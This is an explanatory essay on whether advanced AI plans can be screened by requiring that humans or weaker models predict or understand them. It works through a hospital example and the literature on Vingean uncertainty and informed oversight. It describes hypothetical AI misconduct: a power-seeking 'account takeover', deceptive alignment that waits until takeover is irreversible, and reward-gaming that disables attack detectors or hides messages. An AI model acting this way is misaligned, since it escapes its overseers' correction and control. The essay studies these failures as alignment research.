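# Predictability by Humans or Weaker Models as a Test of Advanced AI Plans

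## What would it mean to require that an AI's plans be predictable?

Requiring that an AI's plans be predictable means that a highly capable system may carry out only those plans that humans, or less capable models that humans trust, can predict or understand. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to behave as the people responsible for them intend. Much of the work in that field tries to shape a system's aims, whereas a predictability requirement screens the system's plans before it acts on them.

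People have proposed this requirement in several forms, and they mean different things by "predict" and "understand". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists "comprehension" among the human capabilities needed to delegate work to an AI, and defines it as the ability to understand both how a system works and what it will do. A person can easily have one of these abilities without the other. A pharmacist may know from experience that the ordering software doubles the saline order every June but have no idea how the software works, while an engineer may know exactly how it works and still be unable to predict what it will order in June. Anyone who writes a rule requiring comprehension has to decide which ability the rule tests.

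### Plans, overseers and misalignment

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that an AI proposes or carries out to reach a goal. "Order 400 vials on Monday" is a plan, and so is "order as many vials as the wards are forecast to need". The overseer is the human, group or model that decides whether the plan may go ahead. An overseer who reads the second plan does not yet know how many vials the AI will order on any given Monday.

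Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls an AI's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend the behaviour and the cause lies in the system's objectives. This excludes mistakes that come from incompetence, such as when an AI tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers wanted, but buys the wrong share. Carlsmith says misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a bad presentation.

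The same idea extends from behaviour to plans. A *misaligned plan* is one that the AI chose for reasons or ends that its overseers would reject if they knew them. Each step of such a plan can be harmless by itself. Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous way to tell faults in a system's objectives from other faults, and this is if anything harder for plans, because the reasons for a choice may not appear in the plan's text.

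*High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes one way an AI could come to have such ends. Developers build a system by trial and error without seeing how it works inside, and the system ends up planning toward states of the world that nobody meant it to seek, much as a chess program plans toward checkmate. Such a system is *deceptively aligned* if it behaves as its trainers want in order to pursue a different goal later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, described this worry in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He said that very capable AI agents that understand their own situation might realise that they are misaligned and hide it until they no longer need to. He presented this as a plausible failure that ordinary testing might not reveal in time.

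### A hospital and three plans

Suppose a hospital keeps running out of drugs and asks an AI to end the shortages. The AI can read the order history and ward records, and the head pharmacist oversees its work.

The AI might propose a plan that any pharmacist would have thought of, a *supplier switch*, in which the hospital buys the scarce drugs from two other wholesalers it has used before instead of from its current one.

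The AI might propose a reordering scheme unlike anything the pharmacist has seen. The scheme bases order sizes on forecasts of each ward's use, has the wards share stock, and lets some cheap, easily replaced drugs run low so that the hospital can hold more of the drugs that often become unavailable. In this example, we assume the scheme works and does no harm.

Or it might propose an *account takeover*, which also ends the shortages but permanently moves the purchasing accounts under credentials that only the AI can change. In this example, the AI chooses this plan partly because lasting control of the accounts would be useful whatever it did next. This motive is central to Carlsmith's report, which argues that sufficiently strategic planners have an incentive to gain and keep power because power helps with almost any objective. The pharmacist would reject that reason if she knew it, so the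 account takeover is a misaligned plan.

### Three acceptance rules

"The plan must be predictable" could mean any of three requirements. Under each, the pharmacist keeps her ordinary right to refuse a plan she dislikes, and she can also refuse plans she has no particular objection to if they fail the requirement.

*Prediction in advance* means saying what the AI will do before seeing its plan. The overseer commits to a forecast based on the task and whatever she knows about the AI and the situation. The AI then reveals its plan, and she rejects it if it departs from the forecast by more than an agreed margin. The difficulty depends heavily on that margin, since it is easy to forecast that the AI will change suppliers but hard to forecast the exact split of the heparin order between two wholesalers. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* proposes a numerical version for AI developers,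 in which their average prediction error may not exceed a fixed limit.

*Prediction of consequences* means being shown a plan before anyone acts on it and saying what it will bring about. The pharmacist predicts how the plan will affect stocks, costs and who can do what afterwards, and she rejects it if she isn't confident in her prediction or dislikes what she foresees. Nobody can check her forecast against the outcome until the plan has run, so she has to rely on her record with earlier plans, a small trial or a second opinion. Prediction is harder when the plan is itself a rule. If the AI proposes to try several ordering patterns for a month and keep whichever works, she also has to predict what the AI will count as working.

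Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI" is an early idea related to this rule. *Tools versus agents* sets out his distinction between a tool AI and an agent AI. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. The tool AI then reports that action, its likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives, while the agent AI executes the action. The tool's report helps people judge the consequences, but it is only as reliable as the system that wrote it.

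*Understanding of reasons* is knowing why the AI chose the plan. The pharmacist receives the plan and an account of the choice, which lists the options the AI considered and the effects it counted in the plan's favour. She judges whether the account really explains the choice and whether she accepts the reasons. If she cannot explain why the AI chose a plan, she rejects it, even if its effects look good. Getting a true account is the hard part, because an explanation the AI writes is another AI output that needs checking. Informed oversight, a demanding form of the requirement, requires the overseer to know everything relevant that the AI knew when it chose.

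The rules sort the hospital's plans differently:

| Rule | Supplier switch | Reordering scheme | Account takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in advance | Accept | Reject, since nobody forecast it | Reject as a surprise; if she did forecast it, the rule raises no objection |
| Prediction of consequences | Accept | Accept, if she can work through the ordering rule | Reject, if she traces what the new credentials do; accept, if she thinks only about drug stocks |
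| Understanding of reasons | Accept, if the reasons are the obvious ones | Accept, if she can follow the reasoning | Reject, if the account of the reasons is true |

Prediction in advance can't distinguish the good reordering scheme from the account takeover, because both are surprises. Prediction of consequences can, but only if the pharmacist checks the credentials as well as the stock. Understanding of reasons is the only rule that directly tests for what makes a plan misaligned. It could even catch a bad supplier switch, such as one the AI chose because the new wholesaler lets it place orders without a countersignature. An overseer watching only the steps and their effects on stock would see a routine change of wholesaler.

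Robotics researchers have had the same problem with terminology. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) surveyed work on robot behaviour that a human observer can make sense of, and found "explicable", "predictable" and "legible" used with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. The survey's definitions of "explicable" and "predictable" assume that the observer knows the robot's goal. A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects, and predictable if it leaves the observer in little doubt about the remaining steps. A plan is legible if it leaves the observer in little doubt about which goal the robot is pursuing.

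In their example, a robot crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. The observer expects it to head straight for the goal. The robot may take a detour because its arm would hit a wall on the direct route, and an observer who does not know about the arm will find the detour inexplicable. But once the robot has set off on the detour, there may be only one way left to finish, and the observer can then predict every step. Conversely, when several routes are equally short, all of them are explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take.

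Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a predictable plan must also be explicable if the prediction is made before the robot moves, but not if it is made afterwards. Predicting a plan in advance therefore has to mean forecasting it before the AI takes its first step. If the hospital let the AI begin and then asked whether the rest was foreseeable, the account takeover would do well on the test, because its later steps are easy to foresee once the AI has changed the credentials.

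Whether a plan is predictable also depends on whose expectations count. According to the same survey, it is reasonable to assume that people expect a robot arm to take short paths. But people's expectations differ widely for tasks with many possible steps, so the finance director might have predicted a plan that astonishes the pharmacist. A model of expectations learned from a crowd probably doesn't reveal much about an individual's expectations for such tasks, according to the survey.

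### Why the idea attracts people

A predictability rule does not seem to need a full statement of human values, which nobody has. Partial statements can go badly wrong. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants as a very advanced AI might serve people. In one scenario, the humans get satisfaction from killing the anteaters that threaten the colonies, and they end up farming anteaters and releasing them near the ants to have more to kill. The ants could not have predicted this or understood it afterwards.

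With a gate, the pharmacist only has to recognise trouble in one particular plan, rather than write down in advance everything the hospital cares about. *Tools versus agents* gives the extreme example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. A reader can reject the first plan without having a theory of value.

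Predictability is also practical to test, because people can write down a forecast and score it without first settling what the AI "really wants." *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that predictability is crucial for control, alignment and safety, and that developers should prioritize it over performance.

These rules still depend on human values more than they appear to, though. Of the three, only prediction in advance uses no values at all, so the hospital can't learn from a correct forecast whether the plan is any good. When the pharmacist judges consequences or reasons, she uses her own values whenever she rejects a plan. The hospital has replaced a specification of values with her case-by-case judgement. That may well be a good trade, but it makes the result depend on how much she can see of each plan's consequences or reasons.

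### Two doubts

Requiring predictability may rule out everything useful. Hospitals want a capable AI for the plans their own staff would not have come up with. Carlsmith mentions AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers intended it to play well but did not foresee its every move. If they had allowed only moves they could predict, it could have played no better than they could. An observer may expect a better planner to succeed without being able to say what it will do, a general difficulty called Vingean uncertainty.

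Conitzer retells the ant story under restrictions much like the acceptance rules. In one version, the humans may only tell the ants things, as a tool AI would. They can convey where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another, the humans may not act on theories that the ants cannot understand, so they identify the fungus but do not act against it, and go on building bridges. In a third, the humans may act on their own theories, provided that the ants can recognise the action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they cannot use an antifungal, which is far beyond anything the ants could recognise, and many colonies collapse.

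Conitzer assumes that each restriction works as intended, and the gap between ants and humans is very wide. The story therefore shows that a working restriction can sacrifice large benefits, but not how much a hospital would lose if its AI were only somewhat better than its pharmacist at ordering drugs. The hospital would lose the reordering scheme if she had to predict the plan in advance, but might keep it if she only had to predict the consequences and could follow the scheme once she saw it. The hospital could also widen the margin of error until surprising plans fit inside it, but that would make it easier for the account takeover to pass too.

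That leads to the other doubt, that bad plans will pass. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that a plan may be explicable or predictable even when the observer has the wrong goal in mind, because the agent can reach the expected goal on the way to a different one. Requiring legibility does not solve this problem, because the observer supplies the set of possible goals. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) formalises legibility as the probability of the agent's real goal, given its behaviour so far, among the goals the human is considering. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) shows that ordinary planning software can produce plans that are more legible in roughly this sense. But if the pharmacist is weighing "end the shortages" against "cut costs", and has not thought of control of the accounts, the AI's actions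 can convince her that it has one of the first two goals when its real goal is the third.

Recognisable actions can serve bad ends too. Conitzer raises the possibility that if ants allowed humans only to redirect them, humans would redirect them toward anteaters to collect the reward for a last-minute rescue.

Deceptive alignment makes this worse, because it gives the AI a reason to be predictable. An AI that wanted control of the purchasing accounts could propose supplier switches for years and wait until nobody could reverse a takeover. Each switch would pass the prediction test, and each correct forecast would make the pharmacist a little more confident in the next one.

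## Can anyone predict a planner more capable than themselves?

The head pharmacist can forecast a supplier switch because she could have come up with it herself. A better planner will sometimes choose plans she could not have come up with, and a short argument about chess suggests that she cannot forecast all of them.

The programmers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could not have predicted all its moves. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, and the programmers could not play that well. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, concludes that they necessarily gave up the ability to predict all its moves when they built a program that played better than people.

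Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, and this also applies to AIs that design their own successors. The entry limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to forecasters who work without a machine's help. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence and got a rejection letter saying that nobody could write that story.

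The argument is right that a weaker player cannot foresee every move a stronger player makes, but it does not rule out foreseeing some of them. A club player can foresee many of Deep Blue's moves, such as when the program has only one sensible way to recapture a piece. The club player still loses because the moves they did not foresee decide the game.

### Surer of the result than of the moves

A spectator who knows only two chess players' ratings can be confident about who will score higher without being able to predict either player's next move. The Elo system estimates playing strength from past results. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula does not use the position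 on the board.

Vingean uncertainty means that as a planner gets better, an observer becomes surer that it will succeed and less sure of the steps it will take. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any position. But he still expects Kasparov to win, a prediction that the result could disprove.

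Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you expect a much harder game against Deep Blue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought very unlikely, you conclude that it has probably seen something you missed, and you expect to do worse. If RandomBlue plays the same move, you conclude that it picked a bad move by chance, and you expect to win sooner.

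The example also shows that good calibration alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance, your probabilities are perfectly calibrated even if you know nothing about chess strategy, because things you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time.

Yudkowsky points out that we can predict the end of a process without predicting its steps. When a friend drives us to the airport through a city we don't know, we know where the car will end up but not which way it will turn at the next junction. A commenter on the essay replied that this isn't strange. A thermostat set to 20°C makes the room's temperature predictable, though nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The system adjusts its actions to produce the result, so the result varies less than the actions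 do.

To predict the destination, though, the passenger has to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, drives well enough and knows the city. Even then, the passenger has predicted only the destination, and the friend may run a red light on the way. Likewise, the pharmacist may be quite sure that a capable AI will end the drug shortages, and she will be right whether it chooses the reordering scheme or the account takeover. She can't predict side effects just from being confident that the AI will reach its stated goal.

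Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, argue that it is hard to know an AI's goal. If the "goal" is only a summary of what the AI tends to bring about, we have to predict its behaviour before we can know its goal. If the goal is something the AI picked up in training, its developers may be mistaken about what it picked up. They imagine a robot trained to find the red square in a labyrinth. When it is released into the world and has access to red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red ground. They grant that knowing a goal written in by hand would solve the problem, but they say the most promising AI systems have no such goal. Chess therefore makes predicting the result look easier than it is, because we already know that Deep Blue's goal is to win.

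### Plans that people would not recognise

An AI is *cognitively uncontainable* in some domain if people can't imagine or search through everything it might do there. Greater intelligence is the classic cause, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program can be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches options that people handle badly. The hospital's reordering scheme could be a surprise of this kind. To find it, the AI only needs to be better than the pharmacist at working through years of ward records.

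In the *strong* form, people would not recognise the AI's solution as a solution even if they saw it. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over some surfaces, but they wouldn't see from a sketch of an air conditioner why it should cool anything, because they don't know the facts that make it work. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that in such cases people may also be unable to put a low upper limit on the AI's success.

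Ordinary uncontainability defeats only acceptance rules that rely on predicting the plan in advance, as with the reordering scheme. Strong uncontainability also defeats rules that rely on predicting the plan's consequences, because seeing the plan does not help the overseer predict them.

However, the air conditioner would baffle an 11th-century householder only if nobody ran it or explained it. If someone switched it on, the householder would feel the cold air. Whether a plan is beyond an overseer therefore depends partly on how much teaching and testing she gets. Testing also has limits. Some plans are too dangerous to try, and the householder could not tell from a cool room whether the coolant was poisonous.

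According to Arbital, how often we should expect the strong form depends on how "rich" the domain is, meaning roughly the extent to which more thinking keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is not rich, because anyone who knows the basic strategies can hold a perfect player to a draw. Human psychology is rich, and people do not know all its rules. Even a noughts-and-crosses program runs on a computer in the real world, however, and Arbital gives the hypothetical example of one that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

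The other argument for expecting the strong form is that people in the 10th century could not have predicted the limits of 20th-century technology. But some domains are so well understood that even a very intelligent agent shouldn't surprise us in them. For example, we can be confident that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Hospital purchasing is only partly that well understood. The stock ledger is simple, but the AI also deals with suppliers and staff, and the pharmacist can't list everything that might influence them.

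### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the Deep Blue argument into a general proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof is by contradiction:

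1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But by definition, no person is.

The definition rules out only predicting an AI's actions "precisely and consistently". Someone who correctly forecasts 95% of an AI's actions can't copy the other 5%, and someone who forecasts only that the AI "will change wholesalers" can't place the same orders. Neither forecaster has become as smart as the AI, so neither contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose large-scale behaviour is predictable even though nobody can find a shortcut to predicting their details. He also quotes critics of the idea that the future after superintelligence is unknowable.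 The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that we could infer a good deal about what follows from the values of whoever creates such systems, and Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities.

A forecast can get the broad pattern right and still miss most of what matters to an overseer. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct why in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A commenter on the forum version of the report wrote that the broad pattern had been predicted long ago, but admitted to having had no accurate predictions of the details.

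Being able to predict a planner's decisions also doesn't make someone as smart as the planner if the predictions take much longer. A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper and get every move right. This would take an unfeasibly long time, and nobody would say that the person plays chess as well as Deep Blue under a clock. Similarly, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an outside observer who knew enough about your brain could in principle predict whether you will choose pasta or ratatouille, but the prediction would take far more computation than the choice. An overseer is therefore still limited by the time and computation that prediction takes. This limit matters less when a plan can wait. The hospital could spend a week studying an ordering plan for next year, but it couldn't do that with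 a plan for a drug that will run out tonight.

The proof doesn't mention the domain either. Taken literally, it would apply to a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses, where a person can already play perfectly. (Even here, exact prediction can fail for a dull reason. If two moves are equally good, perfect knowledge of the game won't tell you which one the program will pick.)

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make 100% safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. This conclusion also assumes that safety requires exact prediction, and I.T. administrators rely every day on that assumption being false. Even if the pharmacist can't predict any of the AI's orders, she can know that it won't change the account credentials if its login doesn't permit it. She then depends on the permission system being secure, which is much easier to check than every order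 the AI might place.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety does not require predicting every output. They ask the weaker question of whether anyone could predict that an AI's behaviour will stay within an acceptable set of outcomes. Their argument does not rely on the theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program is safe to run. They point out that a parallel theorem holds for deciding whether any given program will behave like a calculator, and we still build reliable calculators.

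Their own argument is about self-prediction. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. If a simple procedure could predict whether a given AI would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance. That contradicts the assumption, so no such procedure can exist.

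They concede that this argument rules out only predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own choices with high probability, such as being fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner. Their argument against probabilistic prediction relies on the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), according to which anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. They infer that a predictor good enough to control an advanced AI would be about as complex as the AI, so it would be very expensive and might need to be predicted just as much.

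It isn't clear that this applies to an overseer who can reject plans. The pharmacist can reject every plan she can't predict, so she only has to be right about the plans she accepts. The hospital then loses some good plans because of her ignorance, but her ignorance becomes dangerous only when she wrongly thinks she understands a plan.

### Is a predictable AI useless?

A hospital may not need an AI if its pharmacist can already predict what the AI will do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that predicting every output of an AI would defeat its purpose, and they suspect a general trade-off between a system's intelligence and its predictability. They say a system is arguably not so intelligent if a "dumber" one can easily predict its actions.

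But people often pay for things they could have done themselves, so an AI can be worth having even if all its decisions are predictable. A calculator is useful because it is quick, though its owner could work out the same answers on paper. Suppose the hospital reorders 900 drugs every night by a rule the pharmacist knows well. She could predict every order, but at ten minutes each, they would take her 150 hours. The AI does the work in a few minutes for very little money, and the same system could serve a hundred other hospitals.

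This reply works only if nobody has to make all the predictions. If the hospital requires the pharmacist to forecast each order before the AI places it, she is back to 150 hours of work a night. She could forecast a random 5% of the orders instead, but that would still take seven and a half hours, a full shift. It would soon reveal an AI that often departs from the ordering rule. But if only one of the 900 orders is bad, she has a one in twenty chance of picking it. She would do better to study the ordering rule once and have ordinary software check that each order follows from it. She could also leave the forecasting to a weaker model that she trusts and that costs less than her time.

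An AI's speed, cost and scale can therefore make it useful even if its overseer could have had all of its ideas. This answers part of the objection, but the hospital still loses plans like the reordering scheme. How many it loses depends on how far the AI is ahead of the overseer, and she can narrow that gap by learning.

### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a stronger player made by DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

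The researchers began by looking for concepts inside the program. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and settles on one. They compared the activity of its neural network along the chosen continuation with its activity along worse ones. Then they looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at each step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity on the chosen line and *z*⁻ its activity on a worse one. Such a vector picks out something that the chosen plan has more of. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

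The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the full version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in the concept's positions. They trained the weaker version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then compared the remaining concepts with human games and removed 27.1% of them as not new enough. After 50 passes through a small set of examples of the surviving concepts, the weaker version reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training. It learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

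Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores also measure how well the players could predict AlphaZero in these positions.

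| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, let a pawn chase it away, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the detour was not the waste of time it appears to be. Several moves later, the weakness let White give up the queen and come out better. Without it, White would have been lost. The grandmaster had missed the idea, but a strong player can follow it after seeing the whole line. That makes AlphaZero uncontainable for these players in the ordinary sense, at least in this position, but not in the strong sense.

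The evidence that teaching caused the gains is modest. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much chance might have shifted that average. This looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so with this split of rises and falls the usual formula gives at least 0.3, though a gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to be luck. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and note that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may have just learned to look for strange moves. The test on the weaker version of AlphaZero included a comparison course of random positions to rule out this kind of general improvement, but the test on the grandmasters did not.

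Still, the result is evidence that the limit in the Deep Blue argument isn't fixed. These players had studied chess all their lives, yet a few worked examples seem to have made them noticeably better at predicting a stronger player's choices. But they still missed more than half of the puzzles, even though the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable. A chess player who doubts one of AlphaZero's continuations can also play it out on a board to see whether it works, and the pharmacist may have no such check.

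## What counts as understanding a plan?

People use "understand" to mean several things. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles scored a point whenever they picked the same move as the program, whether or not they could explain its purpose. An overseer who has to approve plans may also need to predict what the AI would do if circumstances changed, to know the facts and reasons it acted on, or to know how its computation turns those facts into a choice.

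### Four senses of "understand"

Suppose a pharmacist's ordering software doubles the saline order every June. She can *predict its output* well enough to clear shelf space in time and to notice if the software departs from this pattern. Researchers call the accuracy of such predictions simulatability. But the pharmacist doesn't know why the order doubles. The reason might be that the town holds a marathon in June, and dehydrated runners fill the emergency department.

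If the town moves the marathon to September, she can't tell from her record of past Junes whether the extra saline will move with it. To work that out, she has to be able to *answer what-if questions*. These questions are central to the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, in which explaining an event means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. An overseer who can answer what-if questions can look for circumstances in which a plan that works today would do harm.

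She might also *know the facts and reasons the AI acted on*. Suppose the software reads the town's events calendar and orders saline in proportion to the number of registered runners. If she knows this, she can check the calendar for errors and decide whether she accepts the reason. If the software had instead doubled the order because the manufacturer pays a commission on June sales, she would have made the same forecast every year, but she would object once she knew why.

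An engineer who reads the code has a *mechanistic account* of the software, meaning they know how each step of the computation leads to the order. They can find behaviour that nobody has seen, such as cancelling every order if the calendar file is missing. But they can't predict the size of the June order until the town publishes the number of runners. A neural network has no readable lines of code, so a mechanistic account of one has to start from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

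Hearing the right reason doesn't guarantee understanding. The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, including putting the explanation in your own words and working out what follows in similar cases. Suppose the engineer tells the pharmacist, "It's because of the marathon." She now knows the reason, but if the town announces a cycling race and she can't tell whether to expect more saline, she doesn't yet understand why the order doubles.

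### Informed oversight

A plan is misaligned because of the AI's reasons or ends, so an overseer who wants to catch misaligned plans mainly needs to know what the AI acted on. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, called the problem of getting that knowledge to the overseer *informed oversight*.

Christiano came to the problem through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an AI learns to take the actions that earn the highest scores. If a person scores the actions without knowing how the AI arrived at them, a very bad action can score well. His early example was an AI that paints. A judge who wants original art can't tell an original from a copy of a painting she has never seen. She can check any paintings the AI looked up while it worked, but if the AI copied from paintings stored in its weights, she has no list to check, and Christiano thought she would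 need new techniques to get at the information.

In a later example, someone trains an AI to defend a computer system and gives it a high score whenever there appears to have been no attack. The AI searches for actions that will lead its owner to conclude that there was no attack. It can do this by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would reveal them. The owner could watch every bit that crosses the network and still miss the sabotage, because the bits mean almost nothing to someone who doesn't know what they do. Christiano concluded that the owner has to understand what the AI understands, as well as observe everything it observes, to detect any trouble it causes deliberately.

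The AI may understand more than its owner because training adjusted its weights over many examples and kept whatever regularities helped it score well. The owner can study the same examples but may not find the same regularities.

An overseer can have this problem even if she is smarter than the AI. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes it using a weaker agent *A* and a stronger overseer *B*. *A* produces an action *y* with true value *U*(*y*), and *B* gives it a reward *B*(*y*). *A* has the right incentive if the reward is an "efficient" estimate of the true value relative to *A*, meaning roughly that *A* can't predict where the reward will be too high or too low. Maximising the reward is then the same task for *A* as maximising the true value. But *A* may have had thoughts while choosing *y* that *B* has not had.

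Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and *A* has to fill in some of its squares while keeping it solvable. *A* solves the whole puzzle and hands over a few squares. *B* can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions don't match those squares, so *B* can't tell whether the squares belong to a full solution. In this case, as a comment on the entry points out, *A* can easily prove its answer by handing over the rest of the grid.

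Now suppose *A* has to produce a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in it, and *B* can't detect hidden messages. Revealing a message would prove that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture has no message. The account takeover is similar. One sentence about the credentials would show that the plan is bad, but no single sentence can prove that a plan has no such hidden problem. An overseer therefore needs some way to get the AI to volunteer the arguments against its own plan.

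Arbital considers letting *B* see *A*'s thoughts as well as its action, but *B* would then need to know enough about how *A* is built to understand them. For informed oversight, however, the overseer needs only the facts the AI knows, which is less than a full account of how it works. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, a statistical method that fits a straight line to data. The fitted line probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't, even though the user would have found it much harder to choose the line by hand.

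*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's version of the idea, in which the overseer must know what the AI knew and must also be correct to endorse its output. The second condition matters because a tired pharmacist could read that the takeover changes the credentials and still approve it.

This version fits the way Shah and colleagues define misalignment, as an AI *knowingly* causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "know" broadly enough to cover even an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training. Like Carlsmith, they exclude mistakes, such as an AI running a power grid that burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. An overseer who knew only what that AI knew might well have approved the same action. Shah and colleagues also expect supervision to get harder as the AI's lead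 over its overseer grows, so for sufficiently powerful systems they plan to use AI to help with the oversight.

### "Only accept actions we understand"

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked Christiano why the overseer needs to know so much. Dai suggested that she could give an action a low score if she can't see the rationale for it, and that the AI could attach an explanation to help her. This would limit the AI to roughly her level, but Dai thought that was acceptable because developers could build a more capable overseer later.

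Christiano replied that Dai's rule could mean giving up a lot. Suppose some action *X* reliably has good results, but it is very hard to work out why. Under the rule, the AI can never take it. By the time the AI can explain *X*, there will be a more sophisticated action *Y* that it can't yet explain. Doctors were in a similar position with aspirin, which they prescribed for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

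Dai said that by "understand" he had meant only that the overseer has to see for herself that the action is good, which she can do by looking at its results. Christiano objected that anyone who accepts the argument "well it worked, didn't it?" still has the original problem, because the AI may have information showing that the action only looked good.

He also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" has a clear meaning. We can't sort actions by whether we fully understand their consequences, because any real action has many consequences we understand and many we don't. An overseer also can't rule out consequences she has never thought of. Even switching suppliers might put a small wholesaler out of business. If the pharmacist rejected every plan that could have an unknown effect, she would reject them all.

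Dai then suggested a test she could apply, asking how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve of an action with bad effects she had not foreseen, but that also happens when she acts on her own ideas. Christiano thought her own ideas were different because people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work. He allowed exceptions for people who get lucky or who run a very powerful search over possible actions, and said powerful searches are scary for the same reason.

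But Christiano had also said that overseers sometimes have to reason that "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past", and Dai pointed out that people who reason this way don't always know why their decisions work. He imagined trying several ways to protect a network while relying on an imperfect detector of attacks. One method happens to make the detector wrongly report no attack, so he uses it more. He has then made the mistake that informed oversight is meant to prevent, even though no AI has deceived him.

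Dai's example suggests that the danger comes from selection. He kept whichever method gave a clean report, which favoured the one that broke the detector. An AI trained on the pharmacist's approval has been through similar selection, perhaps over millions of plans, while her own idea for a supplier switch has not.

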